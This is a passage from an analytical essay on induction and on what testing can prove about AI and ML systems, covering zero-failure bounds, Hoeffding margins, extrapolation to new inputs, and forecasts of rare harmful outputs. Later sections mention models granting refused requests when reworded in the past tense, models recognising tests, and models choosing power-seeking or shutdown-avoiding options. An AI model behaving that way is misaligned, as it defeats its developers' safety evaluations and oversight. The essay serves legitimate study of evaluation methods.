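Ordinary languages may suit the world fairly well, and perhaps nobody uses these contrived ones. But then the suitability of the language justifies the prediction, and that is a fact about the world that someone has to establish. Norton gives the example of Einstein, who spent his later years looking for laws that were simple in the mathematics of four-dimensional space-time and didn't find the theory he wanted. Every trained model involves a similar implicit choice. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. This bias works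 rather like a language in which some rules are short, though a rule that a neural network learns easily might take a page to state in English.

Even a rule that is simple in everyone's language can be the wrong one. Deng and Varzi mention a program that used only portraits to separate criminals from other people with high accuracy. Critics said it was detecting whether people frowned.

### Norton's material theory

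Norton concludes that the search for a universal rule of induction was a mistake. In his view, particular facts about a subject justify each inductive inference about it, which he sums up as "All induction is local." He argues that an inductive conclusion always goes beyond its premises, so any rule of induction fails in some possible worlds. Using the rule therefore makes the factual assumption that our world is not one of them. He adds that nobody has found a single fact that could justify induction in every subject. The best-known candidate is John Stuart Mill's principle that the course of nature is uniform. Norton argues that the principle is false if taken literally, because the world is uniform in a few special respects but not in most, and too vague to use if read more loosely.

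In an earlier article, *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), Norton contrasts two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C. Therefore, all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C. Therefore, all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have the same form, but the first is excellent and the second is terrible. Chemists know that samples of a single element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures, which don't generally share theirs. Beeswax, for instance, melts at a much lower temperature than carnauba wax.

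The same sample can support one conclusion and not another. Norton recounts how Marie Curie examined a few specks of radium chloride and inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride. She could do so because nineteenth-century mineralogists had established, with great effort, that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. She could not have inferred the size of all crystals from those specks, because no fact restricts how large a crystal may be. Size does generalise to some extent among living things, since an insect as large as a person could not support its own weight or get enough air.

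Another of Norton's examples concerns prediction beyond the tested range (degree 4). A series begins 1, 3, 5, 7. It could continue with 9 and 11 as the odd numbers, with 11 and 13 as the odd primes (counting 1), or with 2 and 7 as the decimal digits of 359/2,645. The first four numbers alone don't determine which continuation is right. Suppose, though, that they are the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time. Galileo found that the ratios of these distances stayed the same whichever unit of time he chose. Doubling the unit means adding the distances in pairs. The odd numbers then give 4, 12 and 20, which are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 24, and are ruled out because the ratio changes to 1 to 3 to 6.

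In fact, Norton shows that every law with this property makes the distance covered in the $t$-th interval proportional to

$$t^p-(t-1)^p$$

for some positive number $p$. The first two measurements give $2^p-1=3$, so $p=2$, and every later distance follows. Two measurements and one well-chosen fact therefore support a prediction about any number of further intervals, whereas without that fact even a long table of measurements would leave the next entry open.

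In a separate reply to Goodman, Norton argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004) that, in ordinary life, facts outside the two definitions break the symmetry between green and grue. An emerald, for example, gets its colour from traces of metals such as chromium, and chemists know of no way that the date it is first examined could affect them. A defender of grue could translate chemistry and the rest of science into grue-like terms too, but then the two descriptions may just be two notations for the same facts. Similarly, physicists can add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing any planet's path, and they don't regard the result as a rival theory.

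Whether a held-out test justifies a prediction usually depends on how its inputs were chosen. Norton lists random sampling among the facts that justify conclusions about probabilities.

He also distinguishes losing a reasonable bet from making a bet that was never reasonable. Where the climate is stable and winters have long been snowy, betting on snow next winter is reasonable, and someone who loses is merely unlucky. If the climate is warming, the same bet was a mistake from the start. Similarly, when a model with a 5% error rate misreads one more image from the tested source, the tester has lost a reasonable bet and needn't change anything. But when a model tested on adults raises false alarms about healthy infants, the tester may never have had a reason to expect it to work on them.

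### Do the facts need support too?

Chemists learnt by induction that samples of an element share their properties. On Norton's account, some further fact must have justified that inference, and people must have learnt that fact by induction too. Critics object that this chain of justifications never ends, goes in a circle, or stops at a fact that nobody has justified. If so, the material theory has only moved Hume's problem.

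Norton replies that his regress differs from the one that threatens a universal rule. Someone who tries to justify such a rule needs a rule about rules, then a rule about those, and soon no longer knows what she is talking about. But tracing the support for a fact about bismuth leads to other facts of chemistry and physics, each with its own evidence. In later work, he compares the sciences to an arch, in which the stones hold one another up although no stone came first. Investigators may assume something provisionally, as builders use scaffolding, and support it later. For example, tree rings and radiocarbon dating help to check each other, and a serious error in either would probably show up as a disagreement.

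This is a persuasive account of how mature sciences work but a less convincing answer to Hume, because beliefs can support one another and still be false, and because someone in Adam's position, with no facts at all, could never start. Norton can reply that no actual investigator is in that position.

A bigger problem for testers is that their field has a much smaller body of mutually supporting findings to draw on. Two centuries of chemistry support the claim that bismuth is uniform, but it's unclear whether "large language model" names a uniform kind of thing, like "bismuth", or a varied one, like "wax". The products under that name come from different data and training methods, and companies replace them every few months, so it's hard to see why a regularity in some of them should hold for the rest. Even when the facts do justify a tester's prediction, she can't distinguish it from an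 unjustified one unless she knows those facts.

### From animals to humans

Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem when they test a substance on animals to learn about humans, who resemble the animals in some respects and differ in others. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, in *Brute Science* (1996), argue that such a prediction is sound only if there are no causally relevant differences between the animal and the human. They think evolution makes this unlikely, because species have adapted as whole organisms and a small change in one part can alter how the others respond. Researchers could rule out a relevant difference only by finding out how humans respond, and then they would no longer need the animals. LaFollette and Shanks conclude that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about humans but can do little to confirm them.

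Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that the animal is a good guide, we seem to need the knowledge it was supposed to provide. Steel begins his answer by lowering the standard for a good guide. Two species can differ in relevant ways while a modest claim still holds for both, such as that a substance raises the risk of cancer, even if the risk rises by different amounts.

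Steel then proposes to compare mechanisms, in roughly these steps:

1. Work out in the animal the chain of stages from cause to effect.
2. Use what is known about similar mechanisms to identify the stages at which animals and humans are likely to differ.
3. Compare the two at those stages only.
4. Where possible, compare a late stage through which the earlier ones have to act, since any earlier difference that matters should be visible there.

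His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, while mice are highly resistant, so it matters a great deal whether humans are more like rats or mice. In all three species, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive substance that can damage DNA. Other enzymes then neutralise this substance, far more effectively in mice than in rats. Human liver tissue proved closer to that of rats. Researchers could learn this in the laboratory without waiting to see whether anybody developed cancer.

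I think this breaks the circle in its strict form, because measuring an enzyme's activity in human tissue requires much less knowledge than the prediction about cancer provides. But step 2 is itself an induction from experience with other poisons and other species, and its quality depends on how much relevant experience there is. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson object in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013) that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that a mechanism may behave differently outside the conditions in which researchers studied it.

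A 2006 drug trial in London shows the harm an incomplete comparison can do. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28, and all six became critically ill. Macaques had tolerated a dose 500 times as high. The developers had sensibly compared the part of the receptor to which the antibody binds, and it was the same in both species. Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, traced the different reactions to something this comparison did not cover, a type of immune cell that carries the receptor in humans but not in macaques.

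So Steel's method works when people know enough about the mechanism to guess where differences will occur, as they did for aflatoxin. This fits Norton's view, since the method's success depends on local facts and not just on the method itself.

Software has one advantage over livers because adults' and infants' X-rays go through exactly the same program. If two images produce all the same numbers at some intermediate stage, everything after that stage will be identical too. In practice the numbers will only be similar, so a tester would need to know which differences affect the output.

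### What a tester would have to know

Suppose a hospital's software has a good record of detecting enlarged hearts in adults, and someone proposes to use it on infants.

If Goodman is right, the tester has to know which descriptions of the record are well entrenched and whether any of them conflict. "It reads chest X-rays correctly" and "it reads only adults' chest X-rays correctly" both fit the record, and doctors have long made separate predictions about adults and children. Neither description clearly overrides the other, so she should not yet predict from the record that the software will read infants' X-rays correctly. A tester who relies on simplicity instead has to know that the rules she finds simple are also the ones the software's training tends to produce.

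Norton would ask for a fact that connects adults and infants in the respect that matters for this finding. If the tester knew that a disease looks much the same on the image at any age, that would support a prediction about that disease. But a healthy infant's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, which counts against the prediction about enlarged hearts. Whether the same record supports a prediction can therefore depend on the finding, even in the same patient.

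LaFollette and Shanks's standard would require her to rule out every relevant difference between adults and infants. She could hardly do this without running the software on infants, and until then she could use its record on adults only for ideas about what to test.

Steel's method requires less. If she knows that the software compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest, she can measure both on healthy infants' X-rays and count how many exceed the proportion that triggers an alarm in adults. She would correctly predict false alarms before the software had read any infant's X-ray. But she has to be right about what the software responds to. If it actually relies on the lettering that a scanner prints in the corner of the image, her measurements won't help her predict its errors.

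## What statistics proves about inputs from the same source

Norton counts random sampling among the facts that can justify a prediction. If a tester draws her inputs at random from a source, she can put a limit on how often the system fails across that whole source, including on inputs she never tried, which are novel to degree 1. She doesn't need to know anything about how the system works.

### No failures in a thousand trials

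Suppose an X-ray model misreads an unknown share $p$ of the images in an archive. A tester draws $n$ images independently, and the model reads every one correctly. The model reads any one image correctly with probability $1-p$, so the probability of a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ were 1%, a clean record on 1,000 images would be a fluke of about 1 in 23,000. The tester can therefore choose a small number $\delta$, such as 0.05, and reject every value of $p$ that would have made the clean record less probable than $\delta$. The values she keeps satisfy $(1-p)^n\ge\delta$, which means

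$$p\le 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.299%, or about one image in 334. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit at 95% confidence is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The 95% describes the method. If $p$ is above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests will produce a clean record. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below the limit, because that also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. If all earlier versions of the model misread 2% of images, she might reasonably suspect a mistake in the test.

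### A measured error rate

Most test records contain some failures. For these, the tester can use a bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If the $n$ test inputs are i.i.d., the measured error $\hat R$ and the expected error $R$ satisfy

$$P(|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error:

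$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. If the model misread 5% of those images, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it misreads between 3.6% and 6.4% of the archive. She would need four times as many images to halve the margin.

The formula doesn't include the size of the archive or the complexity of the model. Because the formula is so general, its margin is often wider than necessary. For a clean record on 1,000 images, a one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound limits the error rate only to 3.9%, while the zero-failure bound limits it to 0.3%.

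Both bounds limit how often the model fails but don't show which inputs it fails on. Suppose infants make up 0.2% of the archive and the model misreads every infant's image but no others. It has about a 14% chance of a clean record on 1,000 random images. The tester would then correctly conclude that the error rate is below 0.3%, even though the model is useless for infants. A separate random sample of infants' images would reveal the problem immediately, but somebody would have to suspect that infants are different before collecting one.

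The bounds also assume that nobody chose the model for its results on the test images. Suppose a team trains 100 models that all have a true error rate of 5%, tests them on the same 1,000 images and keeps the one with the best score. If luck affects each score independently, the winner will probably appear to have an error rate of about 3.3%. If the team fixes all 100 models in advance, correcting for this widens the margin in Hoeffding's bound only modestly, from 1.4 to 2.0 points with 10,000 images. In practice, developers use each result to decide what to try next, so their later models depend on the test images and this correction is no longer enough. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposed that developers consult the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers would hardly change if any single example were different. The damage from reuse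 may often be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with results on fresh data in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, and found little evidence of a substantial effect. But competitions end, and researchers may work on a public benchmark for years. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that they may overfit to it over time.

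### The next ball from the urn

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for the next case instead of a limit on the rate. Imagine an urn with white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Laplace began by treating every possible proportion as equally probable. After $s$ white balls in $n$ draws, the probability that the next one is white is then

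$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability that the next ball drawn is white is 91/102, or 0.89, if 90 of the first 100 were white, and 0.99 if all 100 were. By the same calculation, an X-ray model that made no errors on 1,000 random images has about a 0.1% chance of misreading the next one.

Under Laplace's assumptions, the probability that the next $m$ draws are all white after $n$ white ones is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 1,000 correct readings, the model therefore has about a 50% chance of reading another 1,000 images correctly, and about a 9% chance of reading another 10,000 correctly. A hospital that reads tens of thousands of images a year should expect some mistakes from the model, even if it made none in its first 1,000 readings.

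These numbers depend on Laplace's starting assumption as well as on the draws. Carnap studied a family of rules that, for two colours, give the next white ball a probability of

$$\frac{s+k}{n+2k},$$

where $k$ is a positive number. Laplace's rule has $k=1$. Someone who chooses $k=100$ changes her mind more slowly, and after 100 white balls in 100 draws she gives the next white ball a probability of only 0.67. Laplace defended his choice with the principle of indifference, on which people should treat possibilities as equally probable if they have no reason to favour any of them. Critics replied that there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities, and that different divisions lead to conflicting probabilities. Long records make the choice of $k$ matter less, but no finite record makes it irrelevant.

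The order of the draws makes no difference under either Laplace's rule or Carnap's rules. Someone regards a sequence of observations as exchangeable if she gives the same probability to every order in which the same results could arrive. For example, she must consider white then black as probable as black then white. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless sequence as exchangeable has to make the same predictions as someone who believes the draws are independent and come from an urn with a fixed but unknown proportion of each color.

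Exchangeability is a natural formal counterpart of Hume's uniformity principle, because it makes past and future cases interchangeable. Suppose a model misreads exactly one of 1,001 images, and a tester checks 1,000 of them. If the images are exchangeable, the misread image is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance that it is the unchecked one is 1 in 1,001.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because it gives no reason to regard the observations as exchangeable. It doesn't solve Goodman's problem either. After a long run of green emeralds, someone who treats greenness as exchangeable expects the emeralds after t to be green, while someone who treats grueness as exchangeable expects them to be blue.

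Unlike Hume's bread-eater, a tester can make tested and untested cases exchangeable by shuffling them. If she shuffles a fixed archive of images and tests the first 1,000, she needn't assume that the images resemble one another, only that the shuffle was fair and that the model stays the same. Her inference about the rest of the archive is about as secure as induction can get, but it doesn't cover images added after the shuffle, such as those of next week's patients.

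### Failures too rare to test for

The zero-failure limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million inputs takes about three million trials without a failure, which is feasible for some systems but not for others.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the case of software for aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. The two NASA researchers considered a requirement that the software fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. Software doesn't wear out as a turbine does, and its output on a given input, in a given internal state, is either right or wrong. Chance comes in because the surroundings supply the inputs unpredictably. If each input has a probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the software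 receives $K$ inputs an hour for $t$ hours, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}.$$

At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission involves 360,000 inputs, so $p$ can be at most about $2.8\times10^{-15}$. Software that barely meets this standard would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost rarely allows more than ten.

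An extrapolation from engineers' progress in fixing bugs can be correct and still save them no time. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

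Testing is more practical for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot that answers separate questions is in some ways closer to this case than to a flight controller, since a developer can run many copies in parallel. But somebody still has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, which can take much longer than producing it.

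In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice or redundant components, could fill the gap. They concluded that even all the evidence together would fall short of some actual requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, including whether the program that marks the outputs as right or wrong is reliable. They also objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because how much testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for.

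The classical formula may not apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the formula assumes a fixed distribution of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure, and none of these assumptions holds for agents.

### When a clean safety test is informative

Developers often report that a language model gave no harmful answers on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result proves. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but its central results are short calculations that anyone can repeat, and the ones below are correct.

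AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the zero-failure bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. That bound may be reassuring if the harmful answers are merely rude, but much less so if they help someone make a biological weapon.

Kaur also asks how far the clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, one on which the model gives harmful answers at a rate $p$ and a safer one on which the rate is only $rp$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. The clean result multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

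$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

If $p=0.1\%$ and $r=0.5$, the safer model gives harmful answers half as often, and $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 for 520 prompts. Someone who began by giving the two hypotheses equal probability would still give the worse one a probability of 44% after a clean record. If $p$ is 1% instead, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.07 and that probability falls to about 7%. A clean record is therefore informative about common harms but nearly useless for distinguishing between two low rates.

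The point at which even a huge benchmark stops being useful follows from the same formula. Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and asks when a clean record of that size would at least halve the odds of the worse hypothesis. With $r=0.5$, the boundary harm rate is

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000\times(1-0.5)}\approx1.4\times10^{-5},$$

or about one harmful answer in 72,000 prompts. For rarer harms, 100,000 harmless answers don't halve the odds. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a developer who could run and mark ten million prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of catastrophic harm lies below it, because the actual rates are largely unknown.

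She writes that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful answer. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, as her formulas imply, because the worse hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one between two and three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reassuring evidence outweighs alarming evidence. At a rate of 0.1%, a single harmful answer does count against the model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

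The prompts also have to be independent, and benchmark authors often write many versions of the same request. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by

$$1+(25-1)\times0.1=3.4.$$

The 520 prompts are then worth roughly 153 independent ones.

Sample size is only one of the three conditions that Kaur sets for an inference from a test to use by the public:

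- *Statistical sufficiency*: the test is large enough to distinguish the differences that matter from chance.
- *Distributional validity*: the test inputs represent the inputs that the model will meet in use.
- *Structural generalisation*: the good behaviour extends beyond the particular wordings in the test. A model that refuses a request in one form might grant it when somebody puts it in the past tense.

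The bounds measure how well a test meets the condition of statistical sufficiency, but they hold only if the test also has distributional validity, meaning that its inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. She rightly adds that the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. But without some link between the test source and the inputs in use, a clean record puts no limit on how often the system causes harm in use.

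Besides running more prompts, developers can get evidence by having a team attack the model. Suppose the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Failure by a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones provides far less evidence. To measure a team's success rate against unsafe models, developers have to try it on a model they know to be unsafe. Even then, if the new model recognises the test, the team's failure could be weaker evidence than it appears.

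### Forecasting from near misses

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, which gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and one of the four prompts led to a harmful answer about half the time. A test that records only whether a prompt produced a harmful answer does not distinguish this prompt from one that does so once in a million attempts.

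*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that extra information to predict failures that a test was too small to produce. For each test query, it measures the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million for a query that seems harmless, and queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk.

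The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each of $m$ test queries.
2. Convert it into a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises as $p_i$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as the top one in 100,000.

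The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel shape, the relationship in step 3 is approximately linear. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b,$$

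where the fit supplies $a$ and $b$.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although a test with 1,000 queries would probably have produced none.

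Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team tested four Anthropic models, making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and comparing each forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

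The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were much closer than that, some of the others were presumably off by factors of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

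Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling answers. But a real attacker could use any answer that gave useful instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The team also forecast how often models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The errors were similarly small, but the test used only multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations.

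A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If the elicitation probabilities are $p_1,\ldots,p_n$ and the model answers each query once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39%. The forecasts of this total risk, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

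The method needs far fewer trials than the zero-failure bound because it makes a stronger assumption. Hoeffding's bound holds for every distribution, whereas this forecast holds only if the line stays straight beyond the last test query. Ten points are weak evidence that it does, and the test may be too small to have reached the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Extending the line is a prediction beyond the tested range of probabilities (degree 4), even though every new query comes from the tested source (degree 1). The team checked the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular chatbots receive billions of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has since applied the same general approach to 7,725 queries. It uses less compute to estimate each query's risk, and it uses 30% of the queries to forecast the risk from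 the other 70%.

Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. In their experiments, only the number of queries changed. They suggest that developers could get representative queries by sampling past usage or running a small public trial. This might work for ordinary users, whose habits change slowly. But attackers look for whatever the developer has not yet blocked, so a forecast based on last month's attacks may be badly wrong about the first attack of a new kind, even if it is accurate about 100,000 more of the same kind.

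## What can be proved about inputs from a different source

Suppose a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 0.1% of inputs from that source. Later, 98% of its inputs come from the same source and 2% are of a kind that the source never produced. The record puts no limit on how often the system fails on the untested kind, so in the worst case it fails every time. The overall limit is then

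$$0.98\times0.1\%+0.02\times100\%\approx2.1\%.$$

Ten times as many tests would lower the 0.1% to 0.01%, but would lower the overall limit only to about 2.0%. The limit will stay above 2% as long as all the tests come from the old source.

The tester would do much better to test the new kind. If the system also passes 100 random tests on it, the overall limit falls to about 0.2%, with the 5% risk of a misleading result split equally between the two sets of tests. But the tester may not know that the new kind exists, let alone that its share is 2%.

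The 2.1% is a worst case, since the system might handle the untested kind perfectly. But to promise anything better without testing that kind, she has to assume something about how the two sources are related. Arjovsky writes that the problem is unsolvable without assumptions, but that strong assumptions rarely hold in real problems and weak ones have no useful consequences.

### Familiar inputs in new proportions

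The easiest case is degree 2, where known kinds of input appear in new proportions. Suppose an X-ray model misreads at most 0.1% of the images in an archive, and no set of images is more than five times as common at a new hospital as in the archive. That limit applies to the set of images the model misreads, so the model misreads at most 0.5% of the hospital's images.

The assumption has to hold for every set of images, including the set the model misreads, which the tester can't list. Checking that the hospital has the usual share of infants and of patients with pneumonia isn't enough, because the model may fail on images from a particular scanner.

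In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use the same idea to extend a standard theorem about learning. If no sizeable set of inputs is more than five times as common in the new source as in the old one, then roughly five times as many training examples give the same guarantee for the new source. But if the new source contains inputs that never occur in the old one, no number of training examples is enough. They concede that the extended theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the cases people care about.

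### Oatmeal on three mornings

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general argument that a good enough learning method would get untested kinds of input right. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a bowl of oatmeal.

Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings. Before each bowl, she predicts from the earlier ones whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A method of prediction needs an answer for seven situations (no bowls so far, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are $2^7=128$ possible methods. Here are two of them, which both predict T on the first morning:

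| History | Mistakes if she predicts "same as yesterday" | Mistakes if she predicts "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both methods make no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. The other 126 methods have the same counts, because for any method, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

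The same counting applies to new combinations of familiar features (degree 3). Suppose bowls are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. She has tried six of the eight possible kinds, all except the two that are both hot and bright. Those two could turn out in four ways, and all four fit everything she has tasted.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every history the same probability, which amounts to treating each morning as a new toss of a fair coin. Even after two thousand tasty bowls, the next is as likely to be bad as good. The calculation therefore assumes that learning is impossible, which is why all methods do equally well.

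Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks the real world favours her algorithm has to prove it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead ask Wolpert to justify his assumption of equal probabilities. I find their side more convincing, because his conclusion depends on that assumption and he offers little support for it.

A good test record is also evidence against a world in which every way of assigning right answers to images is equally probable. In that world, a model would get all 1,000 of a random set of yes-or-no questions right about once in $10^{301}$ attempts. But this is evidence only about the tested source, because the record would also fit a world in which right answers follow a pattern within the archive and none outside it.

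Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on any average. For every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others.

They argue that this is no objection to most standard methods, because these take two inputs: the data and a set of candidate rules chosen by the user, which they call a model. A method can then be justified *relative* to the candidates. For example, suppose a user supplies 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 random examples, and the method picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. By Hoeffding's bound, she can be 95% confident that the chosen rule's true error rate is within 4.6 percentage points of the best candidate's. A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes has no such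 guarantee, so not all methods are equally justified.

This seems right, but it leaves most of the hospital's problem unsolved. The guarantee applies only to inputs from the same source as the examples. If a rule that detects collapsed lungs and a rule that detects chest drains both fit the examples, the guarantee gives no reason to prefer the first. Someone also still has to choose the candidate rules.

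### Can past success justify a bias?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a developer who defends her choice by citing the past success of similar choices faces the same difficulty again. Each earlier problem, together with its complete solution, can be treated as a single observation. Any solution to the next problem is then consistent with all the observations so far, so the counting argument still applies.

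They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature has a fixed function that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If all possible functions were equally common at the start, about 288 quintillion of them pass all three tests, and their outputs for 0 are spread evenly across the 19 possible numbers. If the fourth number is 0, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

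Ebtekar and colleagues' conclusion that past problems provide no information about the next one holds only if all continuations are equally probable, an assumption that Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject. But Ebtekar and colleagues' underlying point is sound, because any unequal weighting is a bias, and past success can't be its original justification.

Their own answer builds on Solomonoff's preference for short descriptions. Take every possible computer program as a predictor, give shorter programs more weight, and average their predictions. To score a predictor, take the probability $p$ that it gave to what actually happened and charge it $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so that a confident mistake costs a lot. If program $i$ has weight $w_i$, its total loss $L_i$ and the average's total loss $L$ satisfy

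$$L-L_i\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

This holds because the average gives any sequence of events at least $w_i$ times the probability that program $i$ gives it. A program with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the average by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

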